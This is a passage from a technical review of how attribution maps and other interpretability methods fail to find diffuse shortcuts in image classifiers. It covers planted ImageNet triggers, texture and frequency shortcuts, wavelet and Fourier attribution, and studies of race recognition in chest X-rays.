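In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted both localized and diffuse cues in the same network. They altered a small part of ImageNet's training data so that each of 12 triggers would cause a particular misclassification. One trigger, a smiley emoji, caused the network to classify images as "bullfrog".

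| Kind of trigger | Example | Extent | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | 64 × 64 pixels of 224 × 224 | 92–98% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Whole picture | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork | The object | 31–43% |

For their test of 16 attribution methods, they used only the patches. They gave the methods pictures that contained a patch, which is more help than an investigator would have with an unknown trigger. Then they compared each map $s$ with a mask $m$ that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, using the correlation

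$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(s, m)}{\sigma_s\, \sigma_m}$$

Most attribution methods had difficulty beating an edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently on both network designs tested. Five others, including LIME and plain gradients, were modestly better than the detector on average.

This test can't include styles because a style affects every pixel, so its mask would be 1 everywhere. The standard deviation $\sigma_m$ would then be zero, and the correlation would be undefined however good the map was.

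Even for patches, the mask only approximates the right answer. The success rates show that the network responds to the patch, but not that it needs every part of it. Suppose the network recognizes the emoji from a quarter of its area, and a map highlights exactly that quarter. The map's correlation with the full mask would be only about 0.48, but it would get a perfect score on the measure used by Zhou and colleagues because all the attribution lies inside the region. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect the scoring rather than the methods.

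A separate part of the study included styles but tested a different kind of tool. These tools synthesize or search for image features that push the network towards a chosen answer, so the investigator needs no pictures with the trigger. The team surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw all of them. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single tool led to more than 50 percent correct answers overall, and none was generally successful at helping people identify the styles.

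Nobody in the survey saw an attribution map, so its results can't show how maps would work for a style. Several of the tools also design a patch and insert it into a picture, which suits compact triggers. TABOR, another of the tools, was built for localized triggers, and the team had to loosen its settings so that it could alter the whole picture.

A later contest used the same 12 triggers and added four secret objects. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that people have now identified all the patches and natural objects with one tool or another, but that the styles "remain elusive." They suggest that current techniques can't convey a style, that these styles are too hard for untrained people to interpret, or both. The styles changed the network's answer at least 82 percent of the time and the natural objects at most 43 percent, so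 weak reliance on the styles is not a plausible explanation. The styles also came from familiar things such as jellybeans and wood grain, so naming them isn't an obvious obstacle either.

### Measures in newer benchmarks

Most recent benchmarks still depend on a known region. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) describes the common measures. Intersection over Union is the overlap between the highlighted area and the reference region, divided by the total area they cover. The Pointing Game tests whether the highest score falls inside the region, and energy measures calculate the share of attribution there. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a collection with outlined objects. Its localization score requires those outlines, though it also measures properties that don't, such as robustness.

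Scoring maps against an object's outline can be misleading in a search for shortcuts. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow, a map that correctly highlights the snow gets a low score, and one that wrongly highlights the wolf gets a high score. A map can also score well without using any information about the picture. *READ* (2026), which tests methods on video, included a map that always highlights the centre, and it achieved substantial localization scores.

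Large regions cause trouble for the methods as well as the measures. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied satellite and aerial images, in which a field or forest can fill most of the picture. They found localization measures unreliable for such classes. In one example, a network gave "agricultural land" a score of 0.90. Covering part of the land with a black rectangle raised the score to 0.99, so the occlusion method would count that land as evidence against farmland:

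$$\Delta s = 0.90 - 0.99 = -0.09$$

The black rectangle probably disturbed the network. But plenty of farmland also remained visible, and Klotz and colleagues note that hiding a patch may not matter if the class extends well beyond it. LIME has the same problem and tends to give all the patches similar scores. Farmland is the proper evidence in this task rather than a shortcut, but a tint or haze over the whole picture would be just as redundant.

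Diffuse shortcuts are easy enough to add to images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise to every pixel of some skin and chest images and small squares to others. Because it tests a way of training networks to avoid shortcuts, it can measure success by performance on test images in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and this works even when the cue isn't confined to one region.

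Researchers can score explanations of diffuse cues without outlining part of the image. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish maps of networks that relied on noise from maps of networks without this flaw. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts instead of pixels and compares their ranking with the known order of importance. Its concepts include "blurry" and "black", which need not belong to any particular region, but someone has to list the concepts in advance.

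Another solution is to represent the data in a form that makes the cue compact. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) did this with artificial signals, each a sum of sine waves, whose label depended on which of four frequencies were present. A sine wave runs through the whole signal, so no particular moment reveals it, but it occupies a single entry in a list of frequencies. The team could therefore score explanations in the usual way. If $K$ of the informative frequencies were present, they counted how many of the $K$ frequencies with the highest relevance were correct.

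| Method | Network trained with little noise | Network trained with more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| FreqRISE | 100% | 100% |

FreqRISE, the paper's own method, removes random sets of frequencies and records how the output changes. The other two methods used the same list of frequencies but did much worse on the second network, even though both networks classified every test signal correctly. So a suitable description of the data doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The score counts only the frequencies that are present, although the label depends equally on which ones are absent.

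Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, give a clearer example of how it helps to describe a signal by frequency instead of time. They built a small classifier by hand, with one filter for slow oscillations and one for fast ones, so they knew how it worked. Integrated Gradients over time highlighted moments at regular intervals, which didn't explain much. The same method over frequencies highlighted the 1 Hz component for one signal and the 4 Hz component for the other.

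Kechris and colleagues treat choosing a description as part of the task, and in both studies the researchers knew in advance that frequency was the right one. An auditor who suspects no particular cue could still try several standard descriptions, but neither study tested how often this would reveal a cue.

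## Texture and frequency shortcuts

A classifier can recognize an elephant by its outline or by its wrinkled skin, and a map that highlights the elephant fits both explanations. Texture is also hard to locate within the animal. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so one patch is about as informative as any other.

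### Cats with elephant skin

The team wanted to know whether networks trained on ImageNet prefer shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. These percentages include only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

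| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this version chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training data. To check that the repainting had removed the useful textures, they tested a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0 percent of repainted ones.

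This discovery did not come from attribution maps. The paper lists visualizations that highlight object parts among the evidence for the older view that networks recognize shapes.

Whether texture is a shortcut is debatable. Elephants have wrinkled skin in any setting, so texture is a much more reliable cue for elephants than a copyright tag is for horses. But it fails for a pencil sketch or bronze statue of an elephant, which most people would still expect a good classifier to recognize.

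*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the texture-bias result. It points out that style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the animal, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. The transferred texture also included colours and small pieces of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

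Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 percent of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83 percent when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28 percent with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes such as a beak. People kept 76 percent with the 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

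But the edits were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18 percent of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Some of the gap between 80 and 28 percent may come from the edits rather than the networks.

The results for newer networks are less open to this objection, because every network was tested on the same edits. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent of its accuracy under the finer shuffle, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 percent. Other networks, including EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape. The strong texture preference found in 2018 is therefore best read as a finding about particular networks and their training. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical networks relied more on colour, while networks for satellite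 images relied more on texture.

### Frequencies in a picture

A more general way to describe a texture is by its frequencies. Brightness along a row of pixels rises and falls, and a wave that rises and falls twice across the picture has a lower frequency than one that does so 50 times. Like the cosine transform in the study of manufacturing defects, the Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of such waves:

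$$x(m,n) = \sum_{u,v} a_{uv} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(um+vn)}{N} + \varphi_{uv}\right)$$

Here $x(m,n)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ of an $N \times N$ picture. The wave $(u,v)$ repeats $u$ times from top to bottom and $v$ times from left to right, with strength $a_{uv}$ and starting position $\varphi_{uv}$. Low frequencies describe shading and large shapes, and high frequencies describe edges, fine texture and noise.

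A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a class. Each frequency corresponds to a wave that crosses the entire image, so removing one, by setting its strength to zero and adding up the rest, slightly changes nearly every pixel.

### Removing one frequency at a time

Shortcuts that someone has added visibly to a picture are easy to identify, according to Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, while those implicit in the data, such as particular textures or shapes, are difficult. The team first studied the implicit kind in artificial pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the frequencies into four bands, from lowest to highest, and made four datasets, each built around a different band. This is the one built around the lowest band:

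| Class | Frequencies in its pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | Bands 2, 3 and 4, plus a special pattern |
| 1 | Bands 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | All four bands |
| 3 | Band 1 only |

In all four datasets the networks learned class 3 first, even when its only band was the highest. So they learned whatever set a class apart most clearly, rather than always preferring low frequencies. The team then removed two of the four bands from the test pictures. In the datasets built around the lowest and highest bands, the recognition rate for class 2 changed by only one percentage point when the team kept the right two bands. The networks therefore needed only some of the bands to recognize class 2, although its pictures contained all four.

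For photographs, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. To score a frequency for one class, they removed it from the pictures of that class and measured how much the network's loss, its average error, went up:

$$s(u,v) = L(\text{pictures without } (u,v)) - L(\text{original pictures})$$

They kept the 5 percent of frequencies with the highest scores, deleted the rest from every test picture, and ran the network again. If the network relies on these frequencies to recognize zebras, it should still recognize them in the filtered pictures, and it may also classify filtered pictures of other things as zebras.

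| Network and class | Class recognized, original | Class recognized, filtered | Others mistaken for it, original | Others mistaken for it, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18 trained on repainted pictures, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 1.1% | 54.7% |

The zebra result is the most convincing, because the network still classified most filtered zebras as zebras and most other filtered pictures as something else. The Siamese cat result is harder to interpret, because the network also classified more than half of all other filtered pictures as Siamese cats. Wang and colleagues take such errors as a sign that the frequencies are specific to the class. But a picture with 95 percent of its frequencies missing looks strange, and a network might assign most strange pictures to the same class.

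People could name some of these cues once they saw the filtered pictures. The zebra frequencies corresponded to texture. The team confirmed this by giving the network a photograph of a person in zebra-print clothes, which it confidently classified as a zebra. Blending that photograph with one of a horse raised the "zebra" score further.

Changes to training reduced reliance on shortcuts for some classes but increased it for others. AugMix, which trains a network on randomly distorted images, reduced recognition of filtered zebra images from 80 to 16 percent but increased recognition of filtered container ship images from 54 to 88 percent.

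### A search through all of ImageNet

Scoring frequencies one by one is slow, and it can miss a set of frequencies that matter only together. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) estimated that this would take 8,500 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and reduced the time to 220 hours by searching from coarse to fine.

They divide the frequencies into large blocks and try many random selections that each keep 60 percent of the blocks. For each class, they note which selections give the lowest loss. The next round divides those selections into smaller blocks and again keeps 60 percent. After six rounds, the share of frequencies left is about

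$$0.6^6 \approx 0.047$$

or roughly 5 percent. On the ten-class dataset this search found several sets that the older method had missed. With the frequencies it chose for airliners, the network recognized 88 percent of filtered airliners, compared with 8 percent for the older method's choice.

On the full ImageNet, "window screen" had the strongest shortcut. A ResNet-18 recognized 66 percent of the original window screens but 94 percent of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks rely on the selected frequencies for such classes and fail to learn anything more meaningful. That may be true, but a window screen is a fine mesh, so a regular pattern is arguably the right evidence. The 2025 measure also no longer counts false alarms. If filtering makes most pictures look a bit like a mesh, the network would score high on window screens by labeling nearly every filtered picture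 "window screen".

In tests on different kinds of pictures, classes with a frequency shortcut did better than the rest on ordinary photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur. Their advantage largely disappeared on sketches, and they did worse than the rest on paintings, cartoons and toys. This pattern fits the team's argument that the frequencies mostly encode texture. It also means an auditor who tests a model only on new photographs may see the shortcut as a strength.

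According to the paper, common approaches such as saliency maps are limited to shortcuts people can see on inspection, like text, watermarks and colour patches. The team did not run saliency maps on the same networks for comparison. Listing a frequency shortcut's frequencies may also not be enough to identify it. When the team repeated a search on one network five times, the filtered airplane images all had similar stripes, but the stripes ran in different directions and so consisted of different frequencies.

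### Shading in pictures of cloth and tissue

When the task is to recognize a texture, texture is the right cue, and the shortcut may be something else. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend mostly on fine detail, using microscope images of tissue, photographs of fabrics and ground surfaces, and AI-generated images. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images a few at a time and trained a new network at each step.

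Accuracy rose in all four domains, by as much as 10 percent. On the tissue images, a ResNet-50 improved from 84 to 88 percent, close to the 90 percent of a specialized model more than ten times as large. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of objects, the gain was only 0.6 percent.

Unlike most shortcuts, which raise accuracy on ordinary test data, this one lowers it. Şirin and colleagues cite earlier theory that simple features produce larger and steadier gradients during training, so a network can come to rely on a simple cue even if a complex one predicts better. The developer won't notice the problem unless they also train a network on data without the low frequencies.

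Reliance on low frequencies also made the networks fragile. Artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, lowered accuracy by up to 70 percent, and removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40 percent. For galaxy and satellite images, removing the low frequencies lowered accuracy by about 1 percent on normal pictures but raised it on corrupted ones, so they were useful evidence there, though not robust.

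The paper describes the low frequencies as background features, "such as shading or camera effects", but doesn't test this by changing the lighting or the camera. The lowest frequency is the average colour of the picture, which for a tissue sample could reflect the tissue, the stain or the scanner. The experiments locate the problem in the frequency spectrum but, like a hot spot on a heatmap, don't identify its cause.

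The measure of how much each frequency contributes has a further weakness. It is the accuracy a trained network loses when one frequency is removed from the test pictures. For the lowest frequency in the ground photographs, the loss was 28 percent at full resolution and 47 percent at a quarter of the width and height. But the lowest frequency is a picture's average colour, and a network may fail simply because it has never seen a picture without it. The gains after retraining are better evidence, since those networks were trained on pictures edited in the same way as the test pictures.

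A diffuse cue can also be transplanted, much as the horse researchers pasted the tag onto a car. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, discussed here only for one experiment, concerns a network that identifies which AI generator made a picture. The study (2026) combined the low frequencies of a host picture $x_h$ with the high frequencies of a generated donor picture $x_d$:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{Low}(x_h) + \alpha\,\text{High}(x_d)$$

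The donor's fingerprint worked whether the host was a real photograph, a picture from another generator or a plain grey field. It still worked, though more weakly, after the researchers scrambled the high-frequency part across the picture, so most of the signal did not depend on position. The fingerprint is legitimate evidence for this task, but the same test would work for a shortcut that has no location.

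### The same evidence in pixels and in frequencies

A small calculation shows why a pixel map struggles with such cues. Suppose a linear model multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, so that pixel $i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$. The picture has 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176. If a tag of 32 × 32 pixels provides one unit of evidence, each of its pixels contributes on average

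$$\frac{1}{32^2} = \frac{1}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00098$$

If the same unit is spread over the whole picture, the average is

$$\frac{1}{224^2} = \frac{1}{50{,}176} \approx 0.00002$$

which is 49 times less. The model relies equally on both cues.

Now let the diffuse cue be a single pattern of vertical stripes that repeats 20 times from left to right. In column $n$, the pattern is $\cos(2\pi \cdot 20n/224)$, and the model looks for it with weights of the same form:

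$$w_n = \frac{2}{50{,}176}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 20n}{224}\right)$$

On a picture that contains only the stripes, each pixel contributes

$$w_n x_n = \frac{2}{50{,}176}\cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 20n}{224}\right)$$

Each pixel's score is between 0 and 0.00004, and the scores add up to 1 over the picture. The map shows faint stripes from one edge to the other. Software usually rescales a map so that its highest score gets the strongest colour, which would make these stripes visible. But if the picture also has a tag that provides one unit of evidence, each pixel in the tag scores about 24 times as high as the brightest stripe, and the stripes become almost invisible.

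A real photograph would make the map harder to read, because each pixel's value would also include the rest of the scene, which the weights multiply too. These extra contributions can cancel in the total but still clutter the map.

In the Fourier transform, the stripes occupy two coefficients, one for +20 and one for −20, because the transform represents each wave as a matching pair. Each of these coefficients contributes 0.5, and all the others contribute 0. The contributions stay the same if the stripes are added to a photograph that has no stripes of that frequency, because the model's weights on all other coefficients are 0. An auditor looking at a map of the frequencies would see one pair of bright dots.

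By contrast, when the cue is one bright pixel on a black picture, the evidence is all in one place in pixels but divided equally among all 50,176 coefficients in frequencies. Whether a cue is localized therefore depends on the coordinates used to compute the attribution. Most of the literature on heatmaps uses "diffuse" to mean diffuse in pixels.

### Attribution to frequencies

The natural reply is to keep the attribution method and change the coordinates. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, did this by placing a transform and its inverse in front of a finished network, as Kauffmann and colleagues later did for photographs of manufactured products. For a signal with values $x_n$ and ordinary LRP relevance $R_n$, the relevance of frequency $k$ is

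$$R_k = r_k \sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} - \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

where $r_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are the wave's strength and starting position, scaled so that the waves add up to the signal. The total relevance stays the same. For the striped picture, the ratio $R_n/x_n$ is the weight $w_n$, and the formula gives 0.5 for each of the two coefficients.

The team tested this on the same kind of artificial signals that Brüsch and colleagues later used for FreqRISE. The relevance was spread almost evenly across the time steps. When it was measured across frequencies instead, 94 percent of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies. The figure was 80 percent for a network trained with more noise.

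They also planted a shortcut in recordings of spoken digits by adding pink noise, a soft rushing sound, to every "zero". The network then classified 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. Its map over time looked much like a normal network's, except for relevance in the silence before and after the word, which hinted at the shortcut. In the frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where a normal network's map showed little.

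Vielhaben and colleagues describe a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their network for classifying heartbeats was 95.3 percent accurate, and for a typical normal beat the map over time highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. The frequency map assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, which is the signal's average value. Cardiologists have no reason to diagnose a heartbeat from its average, but frequency zero scored highest in 44.3 percent of the test recordings.

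This apparent discovery is easy to name, but the score could be high partly because the formula multiplies by $r_k$, and a signal whose values are mostly positive has a large average. Pale watermarks attracted attribution in the same way, through their large pixel values. The paper infers the shortcut from the relevance scores. A much better test would be to add a constant to the recordings and check whether the diagnoses change.

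Blur weakens high frequencies, so a network that recognizes blur responds to their absence. But because the frequency map multiplies by $r_k$, a wave has zero relevance if blurring reduces its strength to zero. The map would then fail on blur for the same reason that a pixel map fails on an empty strip where a watermark should be.

Brüsch and colleagues observe that most explanation methods assume localized and sparse evidence, meaning that it occupies a few places. Over $N$ random removals, their FreqRISE scores each frequency by the network's average output when it was present:

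$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}(M_i)\,M_i$$

Each mask $M_i$ has a 1 for every frequency it keeps and a 0 for every one it removes, and $\hat{y}(M_i)$ is the output for the signal that remains.

On spoken digits, the results depended on whether frequencies were ranked alone or in combination with time. Removing the highest-ranked 10 percent of frequencies lowered the average probability of the right digit to 0.248. Removing the same share of frequency and time combinations lowered it to 0.139, close to the 0.1 of a random guess. This makes sense because a word depends on the order of its sounds. Adding time gave no improvement when the task was to identify the speaker's sex, since a voice is high or low throughout.

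FreqRISE needed 10,000 altered copies of each recording. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) also criticizes FreqRISE's maps as noisy. The paper describes an alternative, FLEXtime, that learns which broad frequency bands to keep but assumes the signal's properties stay the same over time.

*Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025) reports that the Fourier features of images differ less within a class and more between classes than pixels do. One likely reason is that shifting a repeating pattern sideways changes which pixels are bright but not how strong each frequency is. Attribution maps of Fourier features would therefore be easier to compare across many images.

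### Wavelets

A map of frequencies says nothing about place, which is awkward if the cue is a blurred background or the texture of an ear. Wavelets are a compromise. A wavelet is a short ripple that is confined to a small area, and a picture is a sum of such ripples in many sizes and positions. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, complain that research on attribution has mostly overlooked the choice of coordinates. Their method rebuilds the picture $x$ from its wavelet coefficients $z$ and takes the gradient with respect to those:

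$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial f(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ is the step that turns coefficients back into pixels. This produces several maps of the same picture, one for each scale of detail. For a photograph of an elephant, all of them highlighted the trunk and ears. The network needed fine skin texture there as well as contours and coarse edges, but it needed no fine detail in the background. A pixel map cannot show these differences in scale, which bear directly on the question of texture and shape.

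In the striped picture, the stripes repeat about every 11 pixels. The ripples that match this size and direction form a 28 × 28 grid, so the evidence would fall mainly on 784 coefficients, averaging roughly 0.0013 each. This is far less compact than two Fourier coefficients. But all 784 belong to one size, so summing each map would reveal the pattern, and the maps would still show where it was if it covered only the animal.

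### Naming the result and choosing the coordinates

Most people can't interpret a bright dot at "20 cycles" in an attribution map. Vielhaben and colleagues needed published ranges for human voices, 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women, to tell that one network used the pitch of the voice. A second network, trained directly on frequencies, also used 18 to 20 Hz for female speakers. The team calls this noise because it is far below the pitch of any voice, but they do not know where it came from.

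Turning the important frequencies back into a picture, as Wang and colleagues did with the zebras, often helps if the result looks like something recognizable. The fingerprint of an image generator would presumably look like static. The style triggers that nobody could identify in the interpretability competition suggest that even familiar textures can be hard to recognize once a tool has extracted them.

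Choosing coordinates reflects some prior suspicion about the shortcut, though a much weaker one than suspecting a tag. The team knew when they designed the experiment that pink noise and speech occupy different frequencies, which made the noise easy to see over frequencies. Kasmi and colleagues write that the choice of wavelet depends on the application. The heartbeat network is the best counterexample, since nobody seems to have expected its average value to matter. Routinely checking pixels, frequencies and wavelets would take little extra time with methods based on gradients or LRP.

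Trying more and more coordinate systems until the evidence looks compact would not be a good strategy, however. In the linear model, one can always choose a system whose first axis points along the weights $w$. The first coordinate of any picture is then

$$c = \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and since the model's score is $w^\top x$, this one number carries all the evidence, for a tag, for stripes or for anything else. The attribution is perfectly localized and tells the investigator only what the score already did. Pixels, frequencies and wavelets are useful because people know what they stand for without looking at the model.

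## Race and sex in medical scans

People can't recognize some cues in either an image's pixels or its frequencies. Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but neural networks can, and researchers only partly understand how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social and legal category rather than a biological one, so they had no obvious organ or tissue to examine.

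| Scan | AUROC on the same dataset | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray figures are for one network design and cover Asian, Black and White patients. The other networks only had to distinguish Black from White patients. For hands, the paper also gives a figure of 0.91. The high scores on other datasets make it unlikely that the chest networks depended on something found at only one hospital, such as the metal tokens in the pneumonia study.

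### The explanations they tested

The team first tried to predict race from facts about the patients, without images. If body build explained the result, for example, a model given only body-mass index should have done nearly as well as the networks.

| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
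| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

Disease doesn't explain the networks' performance either, because they did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal finding. Bone density was a plausible explanation, since earlier studies had found denser bones in Black patients. The team cut off the brightest part of the image to remove this information, but the AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 on one dataset and about 0.95 on another. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

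These tests are less conclusive than the abstract suggests. The abstract states that the networks don't use proxies for race, but the discussion says more cautiously that a combination of features could be partly responsible. An image also contains much more information about a person's build than a single number does. And a network trained on data with equal disease distributions reached only 0.75, which doesn't fit well with the abstract's claim. The main text lists this result but doesn't discuss it. A smaller training set might account for some of the drop.

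Filtering the images didn't isolate the signal either. Networks given only the low frequencies did well until the images were extremely blurred, and networks given only the high frequencies did well on images that the team's radiologists could no longer recognize as X-rays. A map of frequencies would therefore have no single bright spot. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance.

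### Maps, masks and patches

The attribution maps showed no region that consistently mattered. When the team covered the regions the maps highlighted, the AUROC fell, but never below 0.67. So the maps found some of the evidence, although covering random regions of the same size might also have lowered the AUROC. The main text doesn't include that comparison.

Other tests indicate that the signal is redundant. Networks could recognize race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the whole image. When the team divided X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid, removing any one cell hardly affected performance. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a single cell as with the whole image, although a few cells contained little information.

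As with farmland in satellite images, hiding one part of a redundant signal may not matter, even if the evidence in each part is strong. Suppose the cells provide evidence $c_1, \dots, c_9$, each equal to 1, and the network's score is the largest of them:

$$f(x) = \max(c_1, \dots, c_9) = 1$$

Any one of the nine cells is enough for a score of 1, so hiding a single cell doesn't change the score, and the occlusion method gives every cell an attribution of 0. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but the X-ray results suggest a similar problem.

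Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not trace the signal to a location, a frequency band or a known difference between patients.

### Later work on the source

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, suspected that the signal lay in the grey levels rather than in any structure. A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness $b$:

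$$h(b) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i = b]$$

An X-ray's histogram contains no information about where anything is, because shuffling all the pixels leaves it unchanged. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews the research and reports that a histogram alone is enough to predict race. A heatmap of this shortcut could at best highlight all the pixels of some shade of grey.

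The brightness of an X-ray depends on the machine and its settings as well as the body. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical factors such as the direction of the view contributed substantially to the recognition of race. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital still recognized race, so differences between machines can't be the whole explanation. The direction of the view could still contribute, because it can vary on one machine.

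Two other studies also attribute the prediction of race to confounders, which are things that happen to vary with race in the data. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions. They predicted race much less well, and apparently through known confounders. *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compared X-rays of White patients with X-rays of Asian patients, using only those that a network trained to predict race had classified with more than 95 percent confidence. The sets differed strongly in how often the X-rays were described as normal, and the paper attributes the recognition of race largely to non-biological confounders. But this difference is only a cue that the network could have used, since nobody removed it to see whether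 the predictions changed.

These studies suggest that the way hospitals select and image patients is part of the answer. They don't yet explain an AUROC of 0.98 or how much each factor contributes.

### Encoding and reliance

The original networks learned race because the team trained them to. Their success shows that scans contain information about race, but it doesn't show that a network trained to detect disease uses that information. Gichoya and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They inferred this from earlier reports of unequal performance and acknowledge that they established no new disparities.

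A diagnostic network encodes an attribute, such as race or sex, if a probe can predict that attribute from the network's internal features. As with timestamps and other visual concepts, the network may encode the attribute without using it to make the diagnosis.

Sutariya and Petersen measured encoding in networks trained on one American dataset, MIMIC-CXR, to detect 11 kinds of finding. On X-rays from the same dataset, the features gave an AUROC for race of 0.64, far below what networks trained for that purpose achieve. They then tried three ways of preparing the images. Masking blanked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cut the image to a box around the lungs, and the third method enhanced local contrast. None made a noticeable difference to the encoding of race on MIMIC-CXR. These are the results on CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital:

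| Preparation | AUROC for race | AUROC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking removed the most information about race but did not narrow the gap between groups. The gap was slightly smaller with contrast enhancement, which removed none of that information. The paper gives no margin of error for the gaps, so the small differences may be due to chance, but these results do not suggest that encoding less information about race makes diagnoses fairer.

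MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) describes research in which the models that best predicted demographic attributes also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. The researchers are right to say only that these models "may be using" demographic shortcuts, because a model that extracts more detail from every image could encode race better for reasons unrelated to its mistakes.

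A gap between groups can have other causes. Sutariya and Petersen report that when Glocker and colleagues controlled for age, sex and disease, the disparities tended to disappear. The diagnostic models in that work also encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such differences to using one decision threshold for all patients.

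### Measuring reliance by changing the encoding

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, test for shortcuts directly by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether its errors become more or less unequal. They count an attribute as a shortcut only if using it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, because an attribute such as age can be legitimate evidence of disease.

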